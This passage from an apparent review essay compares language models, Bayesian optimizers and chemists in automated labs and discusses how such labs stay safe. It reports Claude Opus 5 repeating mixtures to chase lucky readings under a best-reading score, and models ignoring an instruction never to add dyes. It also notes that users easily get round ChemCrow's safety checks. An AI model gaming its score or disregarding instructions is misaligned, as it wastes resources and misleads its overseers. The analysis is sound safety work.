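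The stored campaign also helps others repeat the work. For each suggestion, Óptima's service records the method, the random seed and, where available, the model's prediction and uncertainty. Another laboratory could reuse the finished program and its settings without asking a language model to interpret the goal again. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the logs along with the action space, constraints, budget, random seeds, and assumptions about cost and noise.

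Logs can have gaps, however. Óptima's optimization service keeps shortened summaries of the inputs, and by default it carries on if it fails to save a log entry. RoBridge's log reveals any later edit, because each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Neither log can record a cause that no sensor or person has reported, such as the shifted light.

Even so, a detailed record lets readers check the published account. Möller and colleagues report that seven runs did not enter the final record of 23 experiments. But their published conversation with Óptima covers 37 runs, R0044 to R0080, which leaves 14 outside the final record. Three had failed a quality check, seven came from a period that a technician said to discard, three were in Óptima's last export but not in the final table, and one never returned a result.

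The difference affects the reported cost. Möller and colleagues put Óptima's campaign at €203, including the language model, which is 13% less than the €233 for the human-directed campaign. The €203 includes chemicals and solvents for only the 23 recorded experiments, at an average of €4.26 each. Seven more runs at that price would cancel the saving, and 14 would make Óptima's campaign about 13% more expensive. Some of the missing runs may have used fewer chemicals, and the other campaign may also have had unrecorded runs, so it is unclear which campaign was cheaper.

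## Language models, Bayesian optimization and chemists compared

La Agente Óptima left most of its choices to a Bayesian optimizer, so its campaigns did not test whether a language model would choose experiments better. Other groups have compared the two methods directly, and one of them also included a team of chemists.

A language model can do well in such a contest without learning from the experiments. If its training data indicates which genes or ingredients are promising, it can list them in order. A Bayesian optimizer usually starts without that information and has to rely on the results. Two groups have shuffled or withheld the results to measure how much language models use them.

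### Shuffled and missing results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, used five existing sets of measurements, each covering more than 18,000 genes. The task was to find the hits, meaning the genes whose loss has a large effect on the cell, for example on how much of an immune signal it makes. A language model picked 128 genes in each of five rounds. After each round, software looked up the recorded results and added them to the next prompt. In a second version, the software shuffled the results, so that each gene came with some other gene's measurement. A model that learns from feedback should then do worse, but none of these did:

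| Language model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 183 | 195 |
| Qwen 2 (7 billion parameters) | 139 | 150 |

(Each figure is the total for the five datasets, averaged over five runs.)

Choosing genes at random would have found about 150 hits. The Qwen model did no better than chance and the Llama model only a little better, so it is unsurprising that feedback made no difference to their results. The Claude result is more informative because Claude's choices clearly reflected some knowledge of the genes, yet the measurements did not improve them.

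Gupta and colleagues also report that classical methods consistently beat the language models. This is mostly true of the two small models, but Claude found more hits than either classical method on three of the five datasets. It fell furthest behind on the dataset for the immune signal interleukin-2, where it found 59 hits and a Gaussian process found 148.

Newer models do make some use of results. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, ran a larger test on CRISPR screens, in which biologists use gene editing to disturb many genes and record which ones matter for some behaviour of the cell. Each method chose ten batches of 100 genes, about 5% of the candidates, in each of 20 screens. The score is the number of hits divided by the number that random choice would be expected to find:

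| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| BioBO, a Bayesian optimizer | 2.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without results | 4.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |

Seeing the results raised Gemini's score by about 8% and GLM-5.1's by about 10%. Edwards and colleagues describe the loss from removing results as consistent but modest. An effect of this size could have gone unnoticed in averages of five runs, although shuffled results should do more harm than missing ones because they mislead. Most of the language models' success came from what they knew beforehand. Some of that knowledge may have been memory of the screens themselves, which biologists had already published.

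Unlike the early flow reactors, AssayFormer uses data from previous campaigns. It is a neural network trained on 1,349 earlier screens to choose which genes to test. During part of its training, it was rewarded only for hits beyond those it would have found without seeing any results, which pushed it to use those results. In one screen, the first 300 genes included 24 hits. AssayFormer's next batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits when it was given those results and seven when it was not.

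AssayFormer alone tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two approaches have different strengths. Gemini found hits quickly in the first rounds and then slowed down, while AssayFormer started slowly and kept improving. Gemini's choices also covered fewer biological pathways in each screen. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer chose the other seven, they found 27.7% of all hits, compared with 24.6% for Gemini alone and 23.2% for AssayFormer alone.

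### BORA and the photocatalyst

In 2020, a mobile robot in Andrew Cooper's group at Liverpool searched for better mixtures of a ten-ingredient photocatalyst. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same photocatalyst to compare language models, Bayesian optimization and hybrids of the two. The comparison required hundreds of campaigns, far too many for the robot, so the researchers ran them on a statistical model of the reaction based on 1,027 real experiments. The highest hydrogen production in this simulation was 28.37 µmol an hour.

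BORA is a hybrid that combines a language model with Bayesian optimization. The language model designs the first batches around hypotheses written in words, such as "alkaline high P10 w/cysteine" (P10 is the catalyst and cysteine the scavenger). Bayesian optimization then normally picks the experiments. When progress stalls and the surrogate model's predictions are very uncertain, the language model either proposes its own mixtures or picks from the optimizer's suggestions.

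Each campaign had 150 experiments in batches of ten, and the group ran 20 campaigns with each method. The table gives the average best rate in µmol an hour:

| Language model | Hybrid, after 25 experiments | Hybrid, after 150 | Language model alone, after 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.5 | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.3 | 20.7 | Not tested |
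| o4-mini | 7.5 | 20.2 | 19.6 |

Bayesian optimization alone averaged 0.6 after 25 experiments and 11.6 after 150. It began with 50 random mixtures, and most random mixtures of these ingredients make almost no hydrogen, so it had little to learn from. The bad start only partly explains the low averages. When the group gave o3 and the optimizer the same 50 starting mixtures, o3 went on to average 24.6 and the optimizer 12.0.

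o3 did better partly because it could generalize. A language model can infer from a few bad results that dyes as a group are harmful and drop all three. The optimizer treated the dyes as unrelated variables and had to learn the effect of each separately, which would be very wasteful with 100 dyes.

The language models' lead seems real, but its size depends heavily on the optimizer's settings, and the optimizer was probably weaker than it needed to be. In the group's 2020 simulations, Bayesian optimization needed about 160 experiments to reach 95% of the highest production, whereas here it reached only 41% after 150. The comparison is inexact because the newer simulation includes later data and has a higher maximum, but the gap is very large. The optimizer's average also rose from 11.6 to 19.1 when it chose one experiment at a time instead of ten. Cissé and colleagues acknowledge that other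 versions of Bayesian optimization might do better.

Choosing one experiment at a time helped o3 too. Without Bayesian optimization, it averaged 27.0 and found the best possible mixture in 15 of 20 campaigns. The hybrid of o3 and Bayesian optimization found it in only two. In the hybrid campaigns with batches of ten, many of the mixtures the optimizer suggested had produced almost no hydrogen, so letting it choose some of the experiments can waste them when the language model is already doing well.

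The second problem was a simulated throw in pétanque, a game in which players try to land a ball close to a target ball. The seven variables included the ball's speed, angle and spin, and a perfect throw scored 100. Over 20 campaigns of 150 throws each, Bayesian optimization averaged 52.6, the hybrid with o3 averaged 98.2, and o3 alone averaged 99.5. Good throws occupy a very narrow region of the search space, which is hard for a Gaussian process to find. The language models could start with a rough estimate of a good throw based on textbook physics.

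### When prior knowledge misleads

The Liverpool group also tested the effect of giving the language model advice by attaching the 2020 article on the photocatalyst to GPT-5's instructions in a hybrid search. The average after 25 experiments rose from 7.5 to 18.5, but the average after 150 fell from 25.1 to 21.8, and none of the 20 campaigns found the best mixture.

The likely reason is that the article reported dropping table salt, which later turned out to help. GPT-5's best mixtures contained an average of 0.34 mL of salt solution with the article attached and 0.96 mL without it. The article's advice was good enough for a fast start, but it probably led GPT-5 to test salt less than it should have.

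Deliberately bad advice did less damage than one might expect. The group gave a hybrid that used o3 five hypotheses that were the reverse of the truth, including that dyes help. It still averaged 20.8, and in 19 of 20 campaigns it moved at least partly away from the bad advice as results came in. In the other campaign, it was still recommending dyes at the end. These results are much better evidence of learning from experiments than the older models' results in the shuffled-results test.

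Language models can also reason their way to a wrong conclusion. In one campaign, GPT-5 inferred after ten batches that adding a base was harmful, although the best mixture contains two bases. It used much of its remaining budget on mixtures without a base and finished at 12.8. An optimizer can waste experiments too, but it doesn't rule out part of the search space because of an argument.

The models also did not always follow instructions. The group told several of them never to add dyes. GPT-5 complied in all ten campaigns at its medium setting, o3 in two and o4-mini in none. Setting the upper limit for each dye to zero would have kept dyes out of every campaign.

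### Four chemists against GPT-5.1

Cooper's group then ran a comparison with a real robot. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues (July 2026), compared GPT-5.1 with four chemists, who were all co-authors. The aim was again to make hydrogen with light, but with 25 possible ingredients: 16 light-absorbing materials, three scavengers, three surfactants, a platinum salt, an acid and a base.

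GPT-5.1 first ran 23 batches of 16 experiments by itself. The chemists and GPT-5.1 then each started from those 368 results and chose ten more batches, or 160 experiments. GPT-5.1 did this twice. The second time, it had a revised prompt, and a person restarted a batch whenever its data analysis failed. Afterwards the group measured each campaign's best recipe 15 more times:

| | Chemists | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 with monitoring |
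|---|---|---|---|
| Different mixtures tested | 88 | 75 | 64 |
| Best recipe, µmol of hydrogen an hour | 126 | 117 | 103 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 17 | 15 |

The chemists won narrowly. Their lead of 9 over the better GPT-5.1 recipe is a little under twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance in the measurements. Their lead of 23 over the other recipe is more than five times its standard error. The chemists ran only one campaign, so another team, or the same team on another day, might have done better or worse.

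The chemists' success also depended on GPT-5.1's earlier work. During the shared batches, GPT-5.1 had found that the surfactant SDS greatly improves mixtures containing nanoCOF2, one of the organic light absorbers. It almost certainly learned this from the experiments. When the group restarted the search 20 times from the beginning, only two of the 320 opening proposals combined SDS with nanoCOF2, compared with 194 of 320 when it restarted 20 times from batch 24 with the earlier results included.

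By then GPT-5.1's proposals stayed too close to its discovery. Only two of the 320 replaced nanoCOF2 with nanoCOF4 and kept the rest of the recipe. The chemists' first idea was to try SDS with the three other organic absorbers, a simple and systematic step that needed no deep knowledge of chemistry. Their winning recipe contained nanoCOF4.

The chemists also tried bolder ideas, such as large amounts of inorganic powder and mixtures with no organic absorber. They tested more distinct mixtures than GPT-5.1 did, even though they ran most of their early mixtures three times and used their whole last batch to retest three finalists. GPT-5.1 had been instructed to repeat experiments to allow for noise, which explains some of its repetition. In its first complete campaign it wrote 89 hypotheses, and the largest group, 30 of them, concerned repeating or slightly adjusting the SDS recipe.

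### Errors that did not stop the experiments

Yeow and colleagues went through GPT-5.1's logs and listed its mistakes. The robot carried out the resulting experiments normally, so nobody would have noticed most of these without reading the logs:

- It treated the whole weight of the platinum salt as platinum, although only about 40% of it is. Its mixtures therefore contained much less platinum than it intended.
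- It ordered the same batch twice, as batches 12 and 13.
- After batch 15, it reported that small changes in the amount of SDS made little difference. In fact, halving the amount had cut hydrogen production almost in half. It corrected this only after batch 19.
- After batch 29, it forgot that the best recipe used 1.25 mL of platinum solution and went back to 0.5 mL for the rest of the campaign.

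GPT-5.1 made the platinum error repeatedly, in most of the restarts in which it attempted the calculation. The error may have affected the outcome, because the chemists' three finalists used 1.5 to 2 mL of the platinum solution. After the batch 29 error, the group reran the last four batches with a new prompt, and GPT-5.1 made the same mistake in two of them.

Yeow and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the limited amount of text GPT-5.1 could take in and to failures of its data-analysis software. A Bayesian optimizer can't make this mistake, because it refits its model to the complete table of results every time. It also wouldn't have needed to calculate the amount of platinum, because it uses only the volumes and the results.

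The chemists had one advantage unrelated to reasoning, because they could see more of the data than GPT-5.1. In the early batches, peaks from the gas chromatograph had begun to split, a sign of too much hydrogen for the detector to measure. People noticed this on the charts and shortened the light exposure from 60 minutes to 15. GPT-5.1 received only the area of each peak, so it could not have found the problem.

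The chemists logged about 35 person-hours of thought and discussion over 19 days, or 13 minutes per experiment. That is practical for ten batches, but would be much less so for a robot that needs a decision after every experiment, day and night. In that case, a somewhat worse choice made immediately may be more useful.

### Three colours and six campaigns

A language model's clearest win with real equipment came in the dye-mixing laboratory at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Qin and colleagues made three target colours by mixing dyes at random, then ran one campaign of 48 mixtures with each method for each target. A mixture counted as a match if its absorbance differed from the target's by no more than the plate reader's stated accuracy at all three wavelengths.

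| Target | Experiments needed by Bayesian optimization | Experiments needed by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The optimizer's first 12 mixtures in each campaign were random, and Claude matched two of the three targets within 12 experiments. Claude's opening survey used five mixtures: equal parts of all four liquids, then each liquid by itself. For targets 1 and 2, Claude finished 11 experiments sooner than the optimizer, and the shorter opening accounts for seven of those. A Bayesian optimizer could easily start with the same five mixtures.

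The rest of the advantage probably came from the choice of model. Qin and colleagues used the standard kernel and noise model from a software library, which assume only that similar mixtures have similar absorbance. Claude fitted straight lines and curves that level off, which suit the task because absorbance rises steadily with the amount of dye until the reading saturates. Claude had to work this out from the numbers alone. It never used the library for Bayesian optimization, although the library was available throughout.

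By the end of the campaign for target 2, however, the optimizer's best mixture was about twice as close to the target as Claude's. Claude took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and the optimizer took 16, both short compared with the roughly four and a half minutes the robot needed to make and measure it. Claude cost about $7 per campaign.

Each method ran only one campaign per target, so luck could explain a good part of the difference, and Qin and colleagues say that more experiments may be needed for a confident conclusion. Twenty campaigns for each method and target would take about 480 hours, or 20 days, of robot time. An optimizer tuned for the problem would also be worth including.

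### Looking for lucky readings

Late in these campaigns, once Claude had concluded that the remaining error was only measurement noise, it kept ordering almost identical mixtures to try to get a better reading by chance. In the campaign for target 3, it got its best score on the 15th mixture. It then wrote simulations to work out how to sample for noise that would improve the score, and ended by repeating the same mixture, but none of this lowered the error further.

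This strategy can raise a score because the score was the best single reading so far. Suppose a reaction has a true yield of 70% and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten readings will average about 74.6%, and the best of 30 about 76.1%, even though the true yield hasn't changed.

Repeating a good experiment is often sensible, because the average of several readings is more reliable than one. Whether repeating also rewards luck depends on how the readings are used. BEAR's group and Yeow and colleagues both measured their final choices again, so a lucky reading would not have helped. If the dye laboratory had scored each mixture by its average, Claude would have had nothing to gain from a lucky reading and might have used its last experiments to explore or stopped early.

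The Bayesian optimizer also spent its last experiments in a narrow region, so a long run of similar mixtures is not unique to language models. But the optimizer could not reason about the scoring and plan around it, as Claude did. Claude's plan wasted some food colouring, and Qin and colleagues could read about it in Claude's saved explanations.

### Knowledge, uncertainty and hybrids

Across these studies, prior knowledge helps most at the start of a campaign and in familiar subjects. Gemini was ahead in the first rounds of the CRISPR screens, and all five hybrids made at least 12 times as much hydrogen as plain Bayesian optimization after 25 experiments. Prior knowledge also gave chemists an early lead in the study by Shields and co-workers.

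An explicit estimate of uncertainty should help when prior knowledge is poor or has run out, because it directs the search to untried places, but these contests provide little direct evidence that it does. Only Gupta and colleagues found a case in which Bayesian optimization beat a language model, and it beat Claude on just one dataset of five. The dye experiment suggests the opposite, since Claude won without being told what it was mixing. Claude's general knowledge of curves and of planning experiments was enough for a problem with four liquids and smooth responses, but it might not be enough for one with many variables and no familiar pattern.

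Hybrids combine a language model with Bayesian optimization to get the benefits of both. They performed best in the CRISPR screens. On the photocatalyst, GPT-5 did better in a hybrid than alone, mainly because it had fewer bad campaigns, but o3 did better without the optimizer. A hybrid is most useful when its two parts fail in different ways and neither is so weak that its experiments are wasted.

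*Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) combines language models and Bayesian optimization within each decision by using a language model as the surrogate model. Given descriptions of earlier experiments, the language model predicts the result of a new one, with an estimate of uncertainty. Bayesian optimization uses these predictions to choose the next experiment. The knowledge comes from the language model, while a fixed formula sets how much to explore.

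These results are all somewhat out of date. The shuffled-results test, the oldest, used models that are now several generations behind. Developers have also replaced o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the models in the two Liverpool studies. Newer models did better even within the Liverpool work. GPT-4o-mini, which the group had tested earlier, soon stopped improving when it worked alone, whereas o3 alone came first. When the group attached a spreadsheet that contained the best known mixture, a hybrid with GPT-5 found that mixture in 11 of 20 campaigns, and one with GPT-5.2 found it in all 20.

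The language models' failures are therefore the results most likely to change. GPT-5.1's forgetting, for example, came partly from a limit on how much text it could handle, and newer models may not reach their limits in a campaign of this length. Its tendency to stay close to a good recipe may be harder to fix, since Claude Opus 5, a later model, also used many of its experiments on near-copies of its best mixture.

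## Where the safety of closed-loop laboratories comes from

GPT-5.1 repeatedly miscalculated the platinum in its mixtures, which at worst led to some poor recipes. Closed-loop laboratories have acted on mistaken assumptions since the 1970s, with few known dangers beyond those of ordinary laboratory work. Four features plausibly explain this: a restricted action space, a narrow objective, a decision rule with no model of the wider world, and people's choice of fairly harmless materials. Older laboratories usually had all four, so we can't tell from their record alone which ones kept people safe. Newer laboratories have changed some of these features and kept others, which allows a rough test of which ones matter.

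### Accidents and near-misses

The published mishaps are mostly minor, such as clogged tubes, jammed racks and spilled samples. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, name toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry and materials science, and the release of a dangerous organism as a main risk in biology. They observe that scientific publications seldom discuss laboratory safety. The lack of reported disasters is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because researchers have little reason to mention accidents, such as a robot arm hitting a balance, when they report experimental results.

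Some hazards come from the robots rather than the chemistry. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues) describes how an inexperienced researcher can enter the wrong target location and drive an arm into an expensive instrument. Mobile robots also carry lithium batteries, which could make a nearby fire worse. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring system from Andrew Cooper's group at Liverpool that watches for fires, missing protective equipment and workers who may have had an accident. It uses colour, depth and infrared cameras and a model that interprets images and text.

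The chemistry in the group's 2020 photocatalyst campaign was mild by comparison. The best mixture made about 21 µmol of hydrogen in an hour, or half a millilitre of gas. Burning that gas would release about 6 joules, enough to warm the 5 mL of liquid in the vial by 0.3 °C. A phone battery stores several thousand times as much energy, and a mobile robot needs a much larger battery.

Mistakes in other kinds of chemistry can be more dangerous. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for better safeguards as these laboratories take on a wider range of processes, and warns of possible accidents "that range from near-misses to catastrophic failures".

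### Lifting one limit at a time

An action space is closed if people have listed everything the system can do, and open if the system can devise its own actions. An objective is fixed if people have defined success, and open if the system can decide what to pursue.

| | Closed action space | Open action space |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | McMullen's flow reactor; the dye-mixing laboratory with either planner | The self-building laboratory, told to open a chromatograph's drawer and free to work out how |
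| Open objective | RoboChem-Flex, when La Agente Óptima wrote its own "green" score | No laboratory yet |

These are matters of degree. Óptima chose only part of its objective, because the operator had also asked for a high yield. The self-building laboratory needed a user's approval before it tried new movements on real equipment. The empty cell is close to the top level of the autonomy scale that Tobias and Wahab use, where people set only high-level research goals. Tobias and Wahab reported in 2025 that no laboratory had reached that level.

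The four explanations predict different results when people lift one limit and keep the other:

| What kept the laboratories safe | Opening only the objective | Opening only the action space |
|---|---|---|
| Closed action space | Changes little | Adds danger |
| Narrow objective | Adds danger | Changes little |
| Ignorant decision rule | Adds danger, because an open goal needs a planner that knows more | Changes little if the rule stays the same |
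| Harmless materials | Changes little | Adds danger if the system can get new materials |

There are very few real cases, but they suggest that safety comes from the limited action space. Óptima's green score was a flawed objective, since it gave full marks to a run with a yield of 15.2%. But the reactor could only pump liquids that a technician had loaded, at settings the equipment allowed, so the flaw only wasted some experiments.

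In the self-building laboratory, the agent opened the drawer by hooking one finger of the gripper behind the front panel, a movement nobody had listed. The goal was very narrow, but the agent could also have met it by pulling hard enough to bend the panel. Protection came from limits on action, which were trying the movements in a simulation and asking a person before using the real arm. Narrow goals don't rule out the collisions that Wattoo and colleagues want to prevent either, because "move to this position" is about as narrow as a goal can be.

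### What the planner knows

According to King, an AI system working on a scientific problem mainly needs to understand that problem's direct context and does not need comprehensive knowledge of vegetables or politics. Tobias and Wahab think most existing planners are far too specialized to "escape" their constraints, and that general-purpose models would be more likely to depart from their objectives. On this view, the older decision rules were safe partly because they contained so little knowledge.

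Two laboratories have changed the planner while keeping the other limits. In the dye-mixing laboratory, replacing the Bayesian optimizer with Claude Opus 5 changed the choice of mixtures but not what could go into a well. Claude had no information about what it was mixing, so the Liverpool catalysis experiment is a better test of whether a planner's general knowledge adds danger. GPT-5.1 could identify the 25 ingredients in that experiment and formed hypotheses about them, and its mistakes still only wasted experiments. General knowledge apparently adds little danger while the planner can choose only from a fixed set of actions and the materials are mild. Neither experiment tested a planner that was trying to cause harm.

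An optimizer's ignorance can also be dangerous. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for these laboratories, points out that a trained chemist recognizes the signs of a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat. A simplex search that receives only a yield at the end of each run can't detect those signs.

Language models cannot be relied on to judge laboratory safety, even though their training text covers hazards such as runaway reactions. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* warns that they can invent reactions and produce false safety procedures. *Safe-SDL* uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a command that the software accepts and one that is safe to carry out. It also reports significant failures by current models on LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety.

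A decision rule's lack of knowledge may therefore protect against elaborate schemes, but it does not prevent accidents, which have been the main problem in laboratories.

### Narrow objectives and the edge of the permitted space

A narrow objective does not penalize dangerous conditions. If it measures only yield, a yield of 80% scores the same whether or not the pressure is rising. Optimizers also often move toward the limits people set. McMullen's condensation searches all finished at or close to the highest permitted temperature and the shortest permitted time, and the campaign run from Los Angeles ended at the maximum amount of reagent. In both cases, people's limits kept the search from going further, which nothing in the objective would have done.

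The objective can also be wrong. In 2022, researchers found that they could turn a drug-design model toward toxicity by changing how it scored molecules. An intruder could similarly change the objective in a laboratory's software, and Tobias and Wahab consider remote "cloud" laboratories a potentially attractive target for sabotage. Typing in a new objective is easy, but it can't make a heater exceed 100 °C if the heater is physically incapable of doing so.

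A narrow objective may also reward using more and more resources. Late in its campaigns, Claude kept repeating similar mixtures to try for a lucky reading, and it stopped at 48 because people had set that limit. If Claude had been able to buy plates and dye, the same score would have given it a reason to buy more.

### Safe ingredients and unsafe mixtures

A closed action space limits the damage any planner can do, but only if everything it permits is safe. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* gives the example of bleach, which is benign alone but hazardous in the wrong combination. People who define a parameter space therefore have to check mixtures as well as ingredients. The ten ingredients in the 2020 photocatalyst search form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. The Liverpool stations had room for 34 ingredients, which would form 561 pairs and 5,984 sets of three. A chemist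 could quickly dismiss most of these combinations but would still have to go through the list.

The order of experiments matters too. Chen and colleagues write the set of permitted experiments at step *t* as

*A*(*hₜ*),

where *hₜ* is the history of actions and observations so far. Bleach may be safe to pump into a clean tube but not into one that still contains acid. A fixed range for each pump can't express that rule, so the software has to keep track of what is already in the tube.

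The software also has to rely on labels. It allows the contents of "vial 3" to be used on the assumption that someone filled the vial correctly. Tobias and Wahab describe how faulty code could lead a cloud laboratory to mislabel or misload materials and produce something noxious, with no knowledgeable person close enough to notice. RoboChem-Flex requires a technician to confirm the vials, which guards against errors that no check on the numbers could catch.

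Much of the safety of self-driving laboratories has come from using small quantities, which Tobias and Wahab credit with limiting the scale of most accidents. This protection weakens as the vessels grow. The mobile robotic chemist of 2020 used vials with 5 mL of liquid, while Cooper's group now uses a robot with a one-litre reactor to help make paracetamol. If a reaction moves from 5 mL to one litre in a vessel of the same shape, it produces 200 times as much heat, but the vessel has only about 34 times as much surface to lose it through. Each square centimetre of wall must then carry about six times as much heat, so a recipe that is safe in the vial may run away in the reactor.

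Small quantities give much less protection in biology because organisms can multiply after they escape, so the choice of organism matters most. Adam grew baker's yeast. Eve screened for malaria drugs using yeast that carried a gene from the malaria parasite, so its wells contained no parasites. King's group chose yeast for other reasons, but that choice made the robots much safer than any software improvement would have.

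Safety depends on having both harmless materials and a closed action space. Safe ingredients give little assurance if the system can order others, and a closed list of actions does not protect against a dangerous mixture that is on the list.

### Checks outside the planner

A safeguard is weaker if a user can prompt the planner to bypass it. ChemCrow has checks against making controlled substances, but *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* reports that these checks depend on web searches run after a request arrives and that people can easily get around them.

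*Safe-SDL* puts the limits in a layer between the planner and the equipment. Engineers describe the laboratory's state *x*, including temperatures, pressures and the positions of the robots. They then write each limit as a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A controller enforces a rule such as

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

which lets the system approach the edge only more and more slowly. Engineers call a suitable *h* a control barrier function.

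Suppose the chemist with the heated tube sets a limit of 100 °C. Then *h* is 100 − *T*, and the rule becomes

d*T*/d*t* ≤ *γ*(100 − *T*).

With *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by at most 2 °C a minute at 80 °C, by 0.5 °C a minute at 95 °C, and not at all at 100 °C. If the planner sets a rate of 5 °C a minute at 80 °C, the controller lowers it to 2 °C a minute, the smallest correction that satisfies the rule. The same limit applies whether the planner is a simplex search or a language model.

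The method works only if the equipment can do what the rule requires. Suppose a reaction warms the mixture by 4 °C a minute and the cooler can lower its temperature by only 3 °C a minute. The temperature then rises by at least 1 °C a minute, and above 90 °C no setting satisfies the rule. Someone has to discover this beforehand and forbid the mixture, so the controller doesn't remove the need to choose safe combinations. The correction also changes the experiment, so the software must record the mixture's actual temperature, or the decision rule will learn from false data.

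For operations that happen in separate steps, *Safe-SDL* borrows a procedure from databases. The software reserves the equipment, simulates the step, tests it against the limits, carries it out and confirms the result. A failure at any point aborts the operation. Unlike a database, a laboratory can't undo every change, such as the mixing of two liquids. Stopping the robots also doesn't stop a reaction that is producing its own heat. The A-Lab's practice of halting and alerting a student is fine for a jammed rack, but a laboratory with more dangerous chemistry would also need a way to cool or dilute the mixture.

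Simple precautions help too. RAISE, the droplet-measuring platform, uses shared channels whose messages don't identify the experiment they belong to, so Möller and colleagues run one experiment at a time. Their software accepts a measurement only if the returned mixture matches the requested one. Such checks can miss errors, as Ginkgo's schema did when it let GPT-5 overfill some wells.

### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

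These laboratories are relevant to the debate over whether advanced AI must be a general agent. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get general capability from many systems that each perform a bounded task, and would have no compelling reason to build one all-purpose agent that pursues broad goals.

Drexler argues that stronger optimization doesn't always mean more danger. Optimizing a machine for one task usually makes it worse at others. A race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. The same should hold for AI if its task is limited in space, time and scope, and if its objective penalizes resource use and side effects. Drexler also distinguishes a system's knowledge from its actions. Knowledge of history, chemistry and sport improves a translation program, but the program still only translates text.

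One of Drexler's examples is close to a self-driving laboratory. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, kidnap test subjects or multiply robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system such a broad task. Separate systems could model biology, manage projects and run experiments in particular laboratories, while people oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and medical use.

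Drexler describes a conventional task as one with bounds on its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. A flow reactor with a yield objective, two ranges and a budget of 20 experiments meets most of this description, but its objective usually includes no penalty for side effects. Adam's predecessor counted the price of chemicals but not their hazards. People kept the side effects acceptable by choosing the materials and settings, so these laboratories support Drexler's conclusion better than they support the argument about optimization.

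The gene-screening contests also fit the idea of combining systems, because Gemini did best when it handed over to AssayFormer, which can only choose genes.

Drexler's expectation that unneeded abilities would be expensive has been less accurate. It implies that developers would remove them, leaving a laboratory with a planner that can do little except plan experiments. Instead, laboratories use general models that can also discuss unrelated subjects such as medieval history, probably because using an existing model is cheaper than training a specialist. Because these planners can do far more than their task requires, only the limits around them keep the task bounded.

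Drexler did not claim that the approach is safe in itself. He warned that bounded services could make dangerous agents easier to build and empower bad actors, and that systems able to act flexibly in the physical world bring special risks.

### The pressure toward general planners

The older laboratories may be poor evidence for Drexler because they were weak. A simplex search would probably have done little harm whatever actions it could take, except by accident, and people who want more useful machines will build systems more capable than that. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to giving advice will lose out to systems that act, which would make relying on tools alone unstable. An agent can choose what data to gather, how long to compute and which outside resources to use, so it becomes more intelligent as well as more useful.

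The economic incentive to build AI agents could be large. In a growth model by RAND, an economy that embraces agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster a year, on average, than one that limits AI to tools. The model assumes that people solve the safety problems, so the figure measures the incentive to build agents, not the net benefit.

*Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* says current self-driving laboratories are excellent at optimization but lack scientific reasoning, and it treats adding language models to them as an open problem worth solving. It also warns that an agent that is overconfident in its predictions could waste hours of robot time or create hazardous conditions.

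Several leading groups have already added language models. A Toronto-led group connected Óptima to two physical platforms, and Cooper's group at Liverpool had GPT-5.1 choose catalyst mixtures. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now has a custom agent that interprets results and proposes the next round. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, asks, "Can you build an AI that acts like a scientist?" Speed is part of the attraction, and Möller and colleagues point out that the language model in the Liverpool contest needed about one hour of reasoning, while the chemists needed almost 35, and that it ran experiments at twice their rate.

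This is good evidence of pressure toward general planners, but a general planner doesn't need an open action space. In the Liverpool experiment, GPT-5.1 could set only the amounts of listed ingredients. In Toronto's system, no language model takes part in the routine cycle, and separate software can refuse a request. Both groups mainly gained chemical knowledge and easier communication, and neither required giving the planner control over the safety limits.

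A flow reactor that chooses its own experiments already decides what data to gather, so it is an agent in that respect. The argument about tools and agents explains why closed loops work better than fixed lists of experiments, but it doesn't show that a planner needs to be able to raise the heater's maximum temperature.

Some groups are also expanding the set of actions their systems can take, or plan to. GPT-5 proposed reagents that Ginkgo then bought, the self-building laboratory devises its own robot movements, and the dye-mixing group plans to let a language model change the robot's procedure. Each change makes the laboratory more useful by relaxing the limit on its actions, which seems to have mattered most for safety.

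### Interfaces that keep the limits

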